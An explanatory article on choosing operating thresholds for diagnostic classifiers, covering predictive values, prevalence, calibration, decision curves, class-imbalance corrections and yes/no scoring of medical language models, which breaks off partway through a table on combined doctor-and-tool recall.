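# Classifier thresholds and predicted probabilities as aids to clinical diagnosis

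## Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of diagnostic error

A diagnostic classifier is a computer program that takes data about a patient, such as a mammogram, a heart tracing or blood results, and returns a number called a score. The score tends to be higher for people who have a given disease than for people who do not. Many of these tools read medical images. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) report in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 950 AI devices by August 2024. Of the 691 they examined, 77% were radiology devices.

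Someone has to choose an operating threshold, the score at or above which the tool raises a flag. The flag can be any yes-or-no signal, such as an alert, a label or a mark on an image. The doctor may see the flag, the score or both, and usually makes the final decision.

The tool, the doctor or both together can make two kinds of error. A missed diagnosis (a false negative) is a verdict that the patient does not have the disease when she does. A false alarm (a false positive) is a verdict that she has the disease when she does not. Lowering the threshold reduces the tool's misses but increases its false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

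### From patient data to a score

Developers start with records of past patients whose true diagnosis they know. In logistic regression, the program multiplies each item of data (age, a blood value, the width of a lump) by a weight and adds the results to get a total, z. It then converts z into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). A fitting procedure adjusts the weights to bring this number as close as the data allow to 1 for patients who had the disease and to 0 for those who did not. The program then applies the same fixed weights to new patients. A neural network that reads scans often ends in the same formula, but the inputs to that last step are quantities the network has computed from the pixels instead of recorded measurements.

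Some scores are meant as probabilities. The ADNEX model, for example, estimates before surgery how likely it is that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers fitted it to 5,909 patients. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses ADNEX as its worked example.

Other scores only rank examinations by risk. Transpara, a commercial program for mammograms, gives each examination a score up to 10, and a score of 10 marks roughly the tenth with the highest risk. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, take 5 cancers per 1,000 screens as typical of European programmes. At that rate, even if every cancer fell in the top tenth, 95% of the women in that group would not have cancer.

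### What each error costs the patient

A missed diagnosis delays treatment or prevents it. In *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023) estimate that 795,000 Americans a year die or suffer permanent disability because clinicians missed a dangerous disease or recognised it late. Five conditions (stroke, sepsis, pneumonia, blood clots in the veins and lung cancer) account for 39% of the harm. The team extrapolated the total by multiplying the yearly number of cases of 15 diseases by error and harm rates from clinical studies, then scaling up to all diseases. Their plausible range is 598,000 to 1,023,000, and more conservative assumptions give 549,000. They did not count false alarms.

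False alarms are far more common than missed cases in screening, and each one usually does less harm. England's breast screening programme recalls about 4% of women for further tests. About 77% of those recalled, some 65,000 women a year, turn out not to have cancer, and their worry can last up to three years, according to *Healthcare professionals' experiences of caring for women with false‐positive screening test results*. Repeated screening makes a false alarm more likely. Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, followed 903,495 American women and estimated the chance of at least one false recall over ten years of annual screening at 56.3% with digital mammograms and 49.6% with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography.

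A false alarm can also lead to a missed diagnosis later if it discourages the patient from returning for screening. Miglioretti (2024), in *False-Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography*, describes an analysis of 3.5 million American mammograms in which 77% of women returned after a correct all-clear, compared with 67% after a false alarm that led to a biopsy recommendation and 61% after one that called for a repeat mammogram in six months. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* covers a separate population in which a false alarm lowered attendance by only about 3%, but the women who stayed away had roughly three times the odds of a cancer surfacing between screening rounds. Women who stop attending may differ in other ways, so the false alarm may not explain all of the increase in odds.

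The OECD's *The economics of diagnostic safety* estimates the combined direct cost of missed, wrong and excessive diagnoses at 17.5% of health spending. Decision theory addresses how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed diagnosis, and the answer differs by disease.

### Counting the errors

Take 10,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease, and one classifier with two possible thresholds. Setting A has the higher threshold and setting B the lower. Four measures describe how each performs:

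- Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease.
- Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not have it.

The last two columns of the table apply the same settings to 10,000 patients of whom half have the disease.

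| | A, 1% have the disease | B, 1% have the disease | A, 50% have the disease | B, 50% have the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 95% | 80% | 95% |
| Specificity | 95% | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Sick patients found | 80 | 95 | 4,000 | 4,750 |
| Sick patients missed | 20 | 5 | 1,000 | 250 |
| False alarms | 495 | 1,980 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Correctly left unflagged | 9,405 | 7,920 | 4,750 | 4,000 |
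| Positive predictive value | 13.9% | 4.6% | 94.1% | 82.6% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.8% | 99.9% | 82.6% | 94.1% |

In the original cohort, moving from setting A to setting B finds 15 more sick patients and produces 1,485 more false alarms, or 99 for each extra patient found. The negative predictive values are high largely because the disease is rare, and even a tool that never flagged anyone would reach 99%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. The tool that never flagged anyone would be right about 99% of all patients, compared with 95% for setting A and 80% for setting B.

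Sensitivity and specificity are calculated from patients whose true diagnosis is known, but a doctor looking at a flag does not yet know the diagnosis. She needs to know how likely the disease is given the flag, and Van Calster and colleagues point out that the predictive values are the relevant figures for this. Manufacturers seldom publish them. Lin and colleagues found that 24.0% of the FDA's public device summaries reported sensitivity and 6.2% reported positive predictive value.

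### Why prevalence matters so much

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease. The positive predictive value follows from it by Bayes' rule:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The rule is easier to use with odds. A flag multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity/(1 − specificity), which is 16 in setting A and 4.75 in setting B. In the original cohort the odds are 1 to 99 before testing, so a flag in setting A raises them to 16 to 99, or a probability of about 14%. At 50% prevalence the odds are 1 to 1, and the same flag raises them to 16 to 1, or about 94%.

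ADNEX shows the effect in real data. Van Calster and colleagues tested it with a threshold of 10% on 894 women, 434 of whom (49%) had a malignant tumour. It flagged 414 of the malignant tumours and missed 20, and it also flagged 164 of the 460 benign ones. Its sensitivity was 95% and its specificity was only 64%, worse than setting B, but 72% of the flags were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity in the 10,000-patient cohort, fewer than 3% of the flags would be correct.

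Researchers often test tools on an enriched case set, a collection with far more disease than ordinary practice has, because otherwise they would need thousands of cases to include a few dozen sick patients. A flag that is right nine times in ten in such a collection may be right one time in seven in a clinic, where the disease is rarer.

It can be hard to tell how much of a difference in screening results comes from the threshold and how much from the prevalence. Ho and colleagues cite figures showing that American radiologists recall about 12% of the women they screen with digital mammograms, and that 4.4% of those recalled have cancer. In England, the recall rate is about 4%, and about 23% of those recalled have cancer. England's stricter threshold for recall explains part of the gap, but prevalence contributes too, since the figures imply about 9 cancers per 1,000 screens in England and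 about 5 in the United States.

Sensitivity and specificity may change when the tool is used on new patients, although the calculations above assume they stay the same. The review *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for pulmonary hypertension* covers classifiers that use heart tracings to detect high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. One of them had a sensitivity of 81.0% and a specificity of 79.6% in its developers' own data, and 93.9% and 58.7% in patients from elsewhere. Lowering the threshold also raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, but such a shift can happen even when the threshold is unchanged.

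### The ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) for every possible threshold. Setting A is the point on this curve with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 80%, and setting B is the point with a false-alarm rate of 20% and a sensitivity of 95%. Changing the threshold moves the tool along its curve, but raising the curve requires a better classifier or better data about the patient.

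The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in the 894 women. If the scores of sick and healthy patients in the cohort follow two bell curves of equal width, settings A and B lie on a curve with an AUC of about 0.96. A classifier with that AUC is excellent by the usual standards, but six out of seven of its flags in setting A are false. The AUC does not depend on prevalence or the chosen threshold, and there is no value above which a tool counts as useful.

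### Calibration

The area under the curve depends only on the order of the scores. If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, the area would still be 0.91, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of the patients with a prediction of 20% have the disease. ADNEX ranked the 894 women well but underestimated their risk on average, since its predictions added up to about 353 malignant tumours and there were 434.

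Poor calibration changes which patients a model flags. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models that predict the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. In 2 million patients, their areas under the curve were almost equal, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. At the usual threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while NICE Framingham would select 206 because it overestimated risk.

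Calibration often fails when a model changes hospitals. A model fitted where a disease is common tends to overestimate risk where it is rarer, but prevalence does not always predict the direction of the error. The same paper describes a model for blocked heart arteries that was developed on patients of whom 31% had the disease. In Innsbruck, where 44% had it, the predictions should have been too low, but they were too high and too extreme. Investigators often skip this check. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, names calibration as the performance measure that studies of machine-learning models most often omit.

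A calibrated probability gives more information than a flag, which is the same for every patient whose score reaches the threshold. In setting A, with the two bell curves described above, a patient whose score barely reaches the threshold has a 2.7% chance of disease, while about one in six sick patients has a score that corresponds to a chance above 70%.

### How a tool enters the decision

The same score can reach the doctor in several forms, and tools often combine them.

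- A label gives a verdict on the whole case, such as "suspicious", or a colour from green to red.
- A mark points to a place on an image. Radiologists call software that does this computer-aided detection (CAD).
- A displayed probability or score comes without a verdict, and the doctor decides what counts as high.
- An interrupting alert opens on the screen while the doctor is working in the patient's record and requires a response.
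- As a second reader, the tool gives an independent opinion on every case. Many European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, and the tool can replace one of them. If it disagrees with the remaining radiologist, another human usually settles the matter.
- In rule-out use, patients who score below a threshold get less human review or none.

The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, one of thirteen studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, used a single Transpara score to decide how many radiologists read each examination and whether they saw the software's marks. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 7, without the marks. One radiologist read those that scored 8 or 9, and two read those that scored 10, all with the marks visible. Other designs rely on the score more heavily. In a Danish simulation, no human read examinations that scored below 5, and women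 whose examinations scored above 9.989 went straight to recall.

The effect of a tool's error depends on how the tool is used. If nobody reads the low-scoring cases, a cancer that the tool scores low will be missed. If a radiologist reads every case, she may still find the cancer, unless the absence of a flag has reassured her.

A correct flag also needs follow-up before it leads to a diagnosis. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the tool's result, and a third decided where they disagreed. When they cleared a woman whom the tool had flagged, two or three senior readers looked again with the suspicious regions marked. A cancer that the tool had found but the first readers had missed would be diagnosed only if the senior readers agreed to recall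 the woman and further tests confirmed it.

Doctors using the tool in setting B may find more or fewer than 95 of the 100 sick patients, even though the tool's sensitivity is 95%. They may find more because they catch some of the five patients the tool misses, or fewer because they dismiss correct flags among the 1,980 false ones. For patients, the important measures are how many diagnoses doctors miss when using the tool, how many false alarms they act on, and whether either number is lower than it would be without the tool.

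## Decision theory on where to set a threshold

Decision theory turns a judgment about the harm of each kind of error into a probability threshold for treatment. A doctor who knows how likely a disease is can use this threshold to decide whether to treat it, and the same threshold is the right operating threshold for a well-calibrated classifier.

### The action threshold

The American physicians Pauker and Kassirer introduced the idea to medicine in 1975. A treatment decision can end in four ways, because the patient may or may not have the disease and the doctor may or may not treat. Each ending has a utility, a number for how good it is for the patient. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write U1 for a sick patient who gets treatment, U2 for a well patient who gets it, U3 for a sick patient who goes without and U4 for a well patient who goes without.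 If the probability of disease is p, the expected (average) utility of each choice is:

- treat: p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2
- do not treat: p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves p × (U1 − U3) − (1 − p) × (U4 − U2). The difference U1 − U3 is the benefit of treating a sick patient, B, and U4 − U2 is the harm of treating a well one, H. Treatment is the better choice when p × B exceeds (1 − p) × H, or in other words when

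p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, calculates it for a patient who may have a clot in a deep vein. An untreated clot kills 10% of patients, and blood thinners cut that to 2%, so B is 8 percentage points. Bleeding from the drugs kills 1% of treated patients who have no clot, so H is 1 point. The threshold is 1/(1 + 8), or 11.1%. It depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm, and a rough estimate of that ratio is often enough. If the ratio is between 5 to 1 and 15 to 1, the threshold is between about 6% and 17%, and the decision is clear for any patient whose probability of having a clot is outside that range.

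"Treatment" can stand for any action that helps the sick and burdens the well, such as a biopsy, a scan or a referral. Thresholds differ between diseases because the ratio of harm to benefit differs. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

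Few doctors use the formula. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, the thresholds it produces have often seemed implausibly far from those doctors act on. One explanation is that people do not maximise expected utility, for instance because they fear regretting having missed something. Another is that analysts have counted the same harm twice by misapplying the model to conditions such as recurrent clots, where the diagnosis is the event that treatment should prevent.

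Someone must also put numbers on all four outcomes in advance. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, avoid this by starting from the patient's probability and calculating how the two errors would have to compare for treatment to be worthwhile. At probability p, failing to treat a sick patient must be at least (1 − p)/p times as bad as treating a well one. Their example is a woman with bacteria in her urine who has no symptoms but a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics would make sense only if undertreatment were at least about 16 times as bad as overtreatment. They judge that it is not that bad and recommend waiting.

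### When a test is worth doing

Doctors can often order a test before deciding whether to treat. For these cases, Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two further thresholds. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the testing threshold, and should treat without testing if it is above the test-treatment threshold. The test is worth doing only between the two, where its result can change the decision.

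Habbema's patient could have venography, an X-ray of the veins that settles the diagnosis but kills 0.2% of patients. Venography is better than doing nothing when 8% × p exceeds 0.2%, where p is the probability of disease, so when p is above 2.5%. It is better than treating at once when 1% × (1 − p) exceeds 0.2%, so when p is below 80%.

Most tests also make errors. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015), in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, give the expected utility of an imperfect test, and setting it equal to that of each alternative yields the general formulas, with T for the harm of the test itself:

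- testing threshold = ((1 − specificity) × H + T) / ((1 − specificity) × H + sensitivity × B)
- test-treatment threshold = (specificity × H − T) / (specificity × H + (1 − sensitivity) × B)

A classifier that runs on data already in the record does almost no direct harm, so T is close to zero, but its flags can still be useless. If B is eight times H, as in the clot example, treatment is worthwhile above a probability of 11.1%. For the classifier from the 10,000-patient cohort, the result at setting A (sensitivity 80%, specificity 95%) should then change the decision only for patients whose probability beforehand was between 0.8% and 37%. At setting B (95% and 80%), the range is 2.6% to 67%. A typical patient in the cohort starts at 1%. A flag from setting B raises that to 4.6%, which is too low to justify treatment, while a flag from setting A raises it to 13.9%, which is high enough.

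### Net benefit

The action threshold tells a doctor what to do for one patient. To judge a tool over a whole population, Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a measure that has since become common in medical journals. With N patients, TP true positives, FP false positives and an action threshold of p_t,

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p_t/(1 − p_t)

The last factor is the weight of a false positive relative to a true positive. It equals H/B, since p_t × B and (1 − p_t) × H are equal at the threshold. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive. Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient, so a net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding 7 sick patients in every 100 with no false positives.

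Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*, give an example of 100 men whose blood test suggests prostate cancer, 25 of whom have a high-grade tumour. Current practice is to biopsy all 100. Using a new marker, urologists would biopsy 72 and find 22 of the tumours, sparing 25 men a needless biopsy but missing three cancers. A urologist who would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer has a threshold of 10%, which counts nine needless biopsies as equal to one cancer found. At this threshold, biopsying everyone has a net benefit of 25% − 75%/9 = 16.7%, and using the marker has a net benefit of 22% − 50%/9 = 16.4%. The marker is therefore slightly worse than biopsying everyone, which could not be determined from its sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 33% without the threshold.

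The same calculation can be used to choose between settings A and B. Setting B gives 15 more diagnoses than A but 1,485 more false alarms, so it is better only if one miss is worse than 99 false alarms, which means an action threshold below 1%. The table gives the net benefit per 10,000 patients, assuming doctors act on all flagged patients and no others. Acting on no one always has a net benefit of zero.

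| Action threshold | False alarms equal to one miss | Setting A | Setting B | Act on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 199 | 78 | 85 | 50 |
| 1% | 99 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| 2% | 49 | 70 | 55 | −102 |
| 5% | 19 | 54 | −9 | −421 |
| 10% | 9 | 25 | −125 | −1,000 |
| 20% | 4 | −44 | −400 | −2,375 |

Setting B is worse than having no tool and treating no one when the action threshold is above 4.6%, and setting A is worse when it is above 13.9%. These figures are the two settings' positive predictive values, because acting on flags does net good only if the share of flags that are correct exceeds the action threshold.

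So whether setting B is sensible depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag leads to surgery, few people would accept 99 needless operations to avoid one miss. If it leads only to a second look at an image, H is tiny and a threshold below 1% may be reasonable. The choice also depends on prevalence. Where half the patients have the disease, setting B finds 750 more of them than setting A, with 750 more false alarms, and is the better choice at any action threshold below 50%.

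### Reading a decision curve

A decision curve plots net benefit (vertical axis) against the action threshold (horizontal axis), with one line for each tool. Two more lines show the alternatives to using a tool. The line for acting on no one is flat at zero. The line for acting on everyone starts at the prevalence on the far left and falls, reaching zero where the threshold equals the prevalence.

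The reader should decide which thresholds are reasonable for the action before checking which line is highest in that range. In the prostate example, Vickers and colleagues consider thresholds from 5% to 20%. Below 5%, a urologist would biopsy almost every 70-year-old, and the risk of infection from the biopsy is around 4%. Hardly any patient with a cancer risk above 20% would refuse a biopsy. The marker's line lies below the line for biopsying everyone until about 11% and above it afterwards, so the marker helps only patients and doctors who are fairly reluctant to biopsy. A statistical model has the highest line throughout the range, so a clinic could adopt it without knowing each patient's preferences.

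If using the tool is a burden, the analyst subtracts that burden from the net benefit. For example, someone who would do at most 30 magnetic resonance scans to find one high-grade cancer, even if the scan were perfect, should subtract 1/30, or 0.033, from the net benefit of any model that requires a scan.

A decision curve cannot show which threshold to use. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, call the belief that it can a "frequent and fundamental misunderstanding", and it persists. *Survival analysis using machine learning in transplantation*, a tutorial, says that the threshold with the highest net benefit "can be considered the optimal threshold for decision-making". But net benefit normally peaks at the lowest thresholds, whatever the disease, because false positives carry almost no weight there. Doctors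 who followed the tutorial's advice literally would treat nearly everyone.

### What a cut-off of 0.5 and the Youden index assume

For a calibrated model, the operating threshold should equal the action threshold, so that the tool flags exactly the patients for whom acting does more good than harm. Many developers instead use 0.5 or a formula that chooses the threshold from the data. Either choice implies a judgment about how harmful a missed diagnosis is, which developers usually don't state.

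A threshold of 0.5 is right only if H equals B, meaning that a false alarm is as bad as a miss. If the scores in the 10,000-patient cohort follow the two bell curves described earlier, a threshold of 0.5 would minimise the total number of errors, but it would miss about 73 of the 100 sick patients and raise about 10 false alarms.

The ADNEX model estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) estimate that 95% of women with a missed cancer die or suffer severe illness, compared with 15% of women whose cancer is detected and 5% of women who have needless surgery. Detecting a cancer therefore lowers the risk of death or severe illness by 80 percentage points and a false alarm raises it by 5, which gives a threshold of 5/85, or about 6%. In their data, where 41% of tumours were malignant,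 ADNEX has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 61% at that threshold, compared with 76% and 90% at a threshold of 50%. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 6% finds about 90 more cancers per 1,000 women and adds about 170 false alarms. That is roughly two false alarms for each additional cancer found, and the estimated harms would justify up to 16.

Researchers often choose the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* gives the usual account, that the index weights false positives and false negatives equally. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that this is true of individual patients only when half of them have the disease. At prevalence P, maximising the index means counting one miss as (1 − P)/P false alarms. Settings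 A and B both have an index of 0.75. In the cohort with 1% prevalence, ranking them equally means counting one miss as 99 false alarms, which is the rate at which they tie in the table.

The weight that the index gives a missed case therefore changes with the population, even though the harm to a patient stays the same. Smits finds it hard to imagine that an oncologist would weigh a missed lung cancer differently in men and women just because it is more common in men. He objects to using the index by default, though it may happen to give a sensible answer in screening, where the disease is rare and a positive result means only a visit to the doctor.

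Thresholds picked from data are also unstable, since another sample from the same population would give a different "optimal" value. Wynants and colleagues warn that accuracy is therefore often lower in new patients, especially when the first sample was small.

### Why one threshold does not suit everyone

Wynants and colleagues argue that one model can need different thresholds. The same risk estimate can guide several decisions, and surgery calls for a higher threshold than a scan. Experts can also disagree about the threshold for a single decision. In 2013 American heart associations lowered the risk at which they recommended preventive treatment, and a later guideline from the US Preventive Services Task Force raised it.

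The threshold also depends on how effective the treatment is. In the 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients and prevents 10% of heart attacks. If the side effect is as bad as a heart attack, the drug is worth taking once a patient's risk of a heart attack reaches 10%. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would drop to 5%.

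Patients with the same risk and the same treatment options may still want different things. A man with young children may care most about catching a cancer early, while an older man may dread the biopsy. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply H by the weight the patient puts on the harms of treatment relative to those of the disease. Doubling that weight doubles the action threshold in their version of the formula. A flag with one built-in threshold cannot adjust for these preferences, but a calibrated probability lets patient and doctor apply their own threshold. Wynants and colleagues make an exception for emergencies, where there is little time to deliberate and fixed risk groups tied to a recommendation work better.

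The best threshold also depends on capacity. Where waiting lists for specialists are long, false alarms delay care for patients who need it, so Wynants and colleagues would give false alarms more weight. In the cohort, setting A flags 575 people and setting B flags 2,075. If the clinic can examine only 575 people and staff choose them at random from those flagged by setting B, they will find about 26 of the sick patients. If they start with the highest scores, they will find 80, the same as with setting A. The lower threshold doesn't help in either case until the clinic can examine more patients. A score that marks a fixed share of examinations, like the one in the MASAI mammography trial, lets a programme set its workload in advance.

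### Two ways to raise recall

A model for a rare disease gives few patients a probability above 0.5, so its recall at that cut-off is low. Developers often blame "class imbalance", the shortage of sick patients in the training data, and try to correct it. They may discard healthy patients at random (undersampling), copy sick ones (oversampling) or invent new ones by interpolating between real cases (SMOTE). They may also make errors on sick patients count for more during training (reweighting). They could instead leave the data alone and lower the threshold.

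van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, compared the two approaches on 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours, 20% of them malignant. They fitted logistic regression models to four-fifths of the women and tested them on the other 674. Without any correction, a threshold of 0.5 gave a sensitivity of about 30% and a specificity of 96%. Lowering the threshold to 0.192, the prevalence in the training data, or balancing the data and keeping 0.5, gave much the same result: sensitivities of 69% to 75% and specificities of 74% to 78%. The area under the ROC curve was 0.79 to 0.80 with every method, so balancing had not made the models any better at telling malignant tumours from benign ones.

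However, balancing the data had distorted the probabilities. It trains the model on data in which half the patients are sick, which multiplies the predicted odds by the ratio of healthy to sick patients in the original data. For these women the ratio was about 4.2, so a true risk of 20% would appear as about 51%. In the 10,000-patient cohort the ratio is 99, so a true risk of 1% would appear as 50%. Giving each sick patient a weight of 99 in a logistic regression has the same effect as including each one 99 times.

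In simulations with 24 combinations of sample size, prevalence and number of predictors, the team found no sign that balancing systematically improved the ranking of patients. Their models were all logistic regressions, but the problem seems to affect other kinds of model too. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, a paper on deaths after heart surgery, cites work in which resampling appeared to improve how some machine-learning models ranked patients but often left them predicting too many events. Developers can rescale the probabilities afterwards, but moving the threshold instead avoids distorting them, and the clinic can move it again if its circumstances change.

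### What miscalibration does to a threshold

If the probabilities are wrong, a carefully chosen threshold will be applied at the wrong level of risk. The balanced ovarian models, for example, overstate risk. A woman with a displayed risk of 30% has a true risk of about 9%, so a clinic that sets its threshold at 30% is actually referring women whose risk is as low as about 9%. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that these models had negative net benefit at displayed thresholds of 30% and above, which means that, by the clinic's own values, women would have been better off if it had referred none of them.

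Underestimating risk leads to missed diagnoses. In the 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues imagine a man with a 40% risk of high-grade prostate cancer. A miscalibrated model estimates his risk at 4%, so he declines a biopsy he would have wanted.

Inaccurate probabilities can cancel out the value of an established model. A study described by Vickers and colleagues (2016) found that the Framingham heart risk model, which overestimates risk in British patients, had a net benefit of zero or less at one widely used threshold. The QRISK model did better in the same population. A hospital that adopts a tool from elsewhere therefore needs to check the tool's probabilities on its own patients before applying a threshold.

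### When the likeliest diagnosis hides the risk

Some tools choose among several diagnoses and report only the most probable one. Like a 0.5 cut-off, this minimises the number of wrong labels but ignores how much each mistake matters. Humpherys and Jones (2026) argue in *Accuracy Is Not Risk* that such a label can correctly identify the most likely diagnosis and still lead a doctor to send home a patient in danger.

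Their main example is a hypothetical patient with chest discomfort. The second column of the table gives the tool's probability for each condition, and the third gives the risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days for patients who have that condition.

| Cause | Probability | Risk if this is the cause | Events per 1,000 such patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux or similar disease | 52% | 0.1% | 0.5 |
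| Muscle or joint pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Acute coronary syndrome (blocked heart artery) | 18% | 15% | 27 |
| Pulmonary embolism (clot in the lung) | 8% | 10% | 8 |
| Aortic dissection (tear in the main artery) | 4% | 50% | 20 |

If a tool reports only "reflux", the risk appears to be 0.1%. Multiplying the probability of each cause by the risk it carries and adding the results gives 5.57%, more than fifty times as much. The tear in the aorta, the least likely cause, accounts for over a third of that total.

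Humpherys and Jones distinguish two errors. The label discards the probabilities of the other diagnoses, and it may lead the doctor to apply the risk of patients who have reflux to a patient who only probably has it. A hospital could correct the second error without changing the tool by recording how often patients labelled "reflux" later die or have a cardiac arrest. That figure would include patients whose tears or clots the tool had missed. But it would still be an average over everyone with the label, so it would understate the risk for some patients and overstate it for others.

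The paper applies the example to a hypothetical health insurer that pays for a scan when the 30-day risk is at least 2%. The patient qualifies, with a risk of 5.57%. If the insurer considered only the diagnosis code, it would use a risk of 0.1% and refuse. It would also refuse if it required a serious cause to be more likely than not, because the three serious causes have a combined probability of only 30%.

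Adding up the risks is reliable only if the probabilities are right for the population in which the tool is used and the risk within each diagnosis doesn't depend on anything else known about the patient. The second condition often fails in practice. For example, a frail patient with a blocked artery may be in far more danger than the average patient with one. Humpherys and Jones acknowledge that when the second condition fails, the weighted sum can be less accurate than a well-chosen label. All their figures are invented for illustration, and they leave open whether doctors decide better when they see the full list. Their arithmetic does show that a tool can correctly name the most likely diagnosis every time and still leave out what the doctor needs to compare with an action threshold.

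### Thresholds for language models

A language model that answers a medical question with "yes" or "no" can be given an adjustable threshold, because it computes a probability for every word it might produce before it produces one. In *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026) divide the probability of "yes" by the sum of the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which gives a score between 0 and 1. By default, the model picks the more likely of the two words, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5 on this score.

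The team tested the method on six sets of medical images with MedGemma, a family of open models that Google adapted for medicine, and with the general-purpose Gemma 3. They chose thresholds on one part of each set and measured performance on another. For fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, the larger MedGemma model had a sensitivity of 70.0% and a specificity of 90.0% by default. Lowering the threshold to 0.072 raised sensitivity to 85.0% and reduced specificity to 79.2%, which halved the missed cases and roughly doubled the false alarms. In this X-ray set, the best threshold was below 0.5 for 11 of 13 findings, so the default answers leaned towards "no".

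"Best" here means the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, which is the Youden criterion again. In the paper's most striking result, the model at its default threshold answered "no" every time it was asked whether an X-ray was normal. That made it useless for sorting patients, but it cleared nobody who had an abnormality. With the Youden threshold of 0.005, it recognised 94.5% of the normal X-rays but also called about 30% of the abnormal ones normal. A clinic that wanted to spare radiologists the normal X-rays would need a threshold much higher than 0.005.

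No threshold can help where the scores carry no information. The larger MedGemma model had an average area under the curve of 0.819 on CheXpert chest X-rays, but 0.494 on retinal photographs for glaucoma, which is no better than chance. The area also depended on the scoring method, falling to 0.743 for the chest X-rays when the researchers asked the same model to write out a probability as text. The models date from 2025, so these figures are weak evidence of how well newer ones read images.

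The scores rank patients, but a threshold of 0.005 for a common finding suggests that they are not calibrated probabilities. A doctor with an action threshold of 10% therefore cannot set the cut-off at 0.10 until someone has used local patients with known diagnoses to find which score corresponds to a 10% chance of disease. Wienholt and colleagues cite a benchmark with a similar result for Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities instead of text. Over 37 datasets, its scores ranked cases well, but a cut-off of 0.5 suited them poorly. The method also requires access to the model's word probabilities, which companies that offer their models only through an online service may not provide.

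## Why raising a tool's recall may not raise the doctor's recall

The net benefit figures for settings A and B assumed that doctors act on every flagged patient and on nobody else. Real doctors do not follow the tool this strictly, and moving the threshold can change how they respond enough to cancel the tool's gain.

### The recall of doctor and tool together

Let S be the tool's sensitivity, f the chance that the doctor acts on a correct flag, and u the chance that she finds a sick patient whom the tool has not flagged. The sensitivity of doctor and tool together is

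S × f + (1 − S) × u

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) gives the equivalent equation for misses by radiologists who read mammograms with computer-aided detection. The formula follows from counting patients, so it holds for any doctor and any tool. The table applies it to the 100 sick patients in the 10,000-patient cohort, using assumed values of f and u to show what can happen.

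| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's sensitivity, S | 80% | 95% |
| Chance of acting on a correct flag, f (assumed) | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Chance of finding an unflagged case, u (assumed) | 0.50 | 0.30 |
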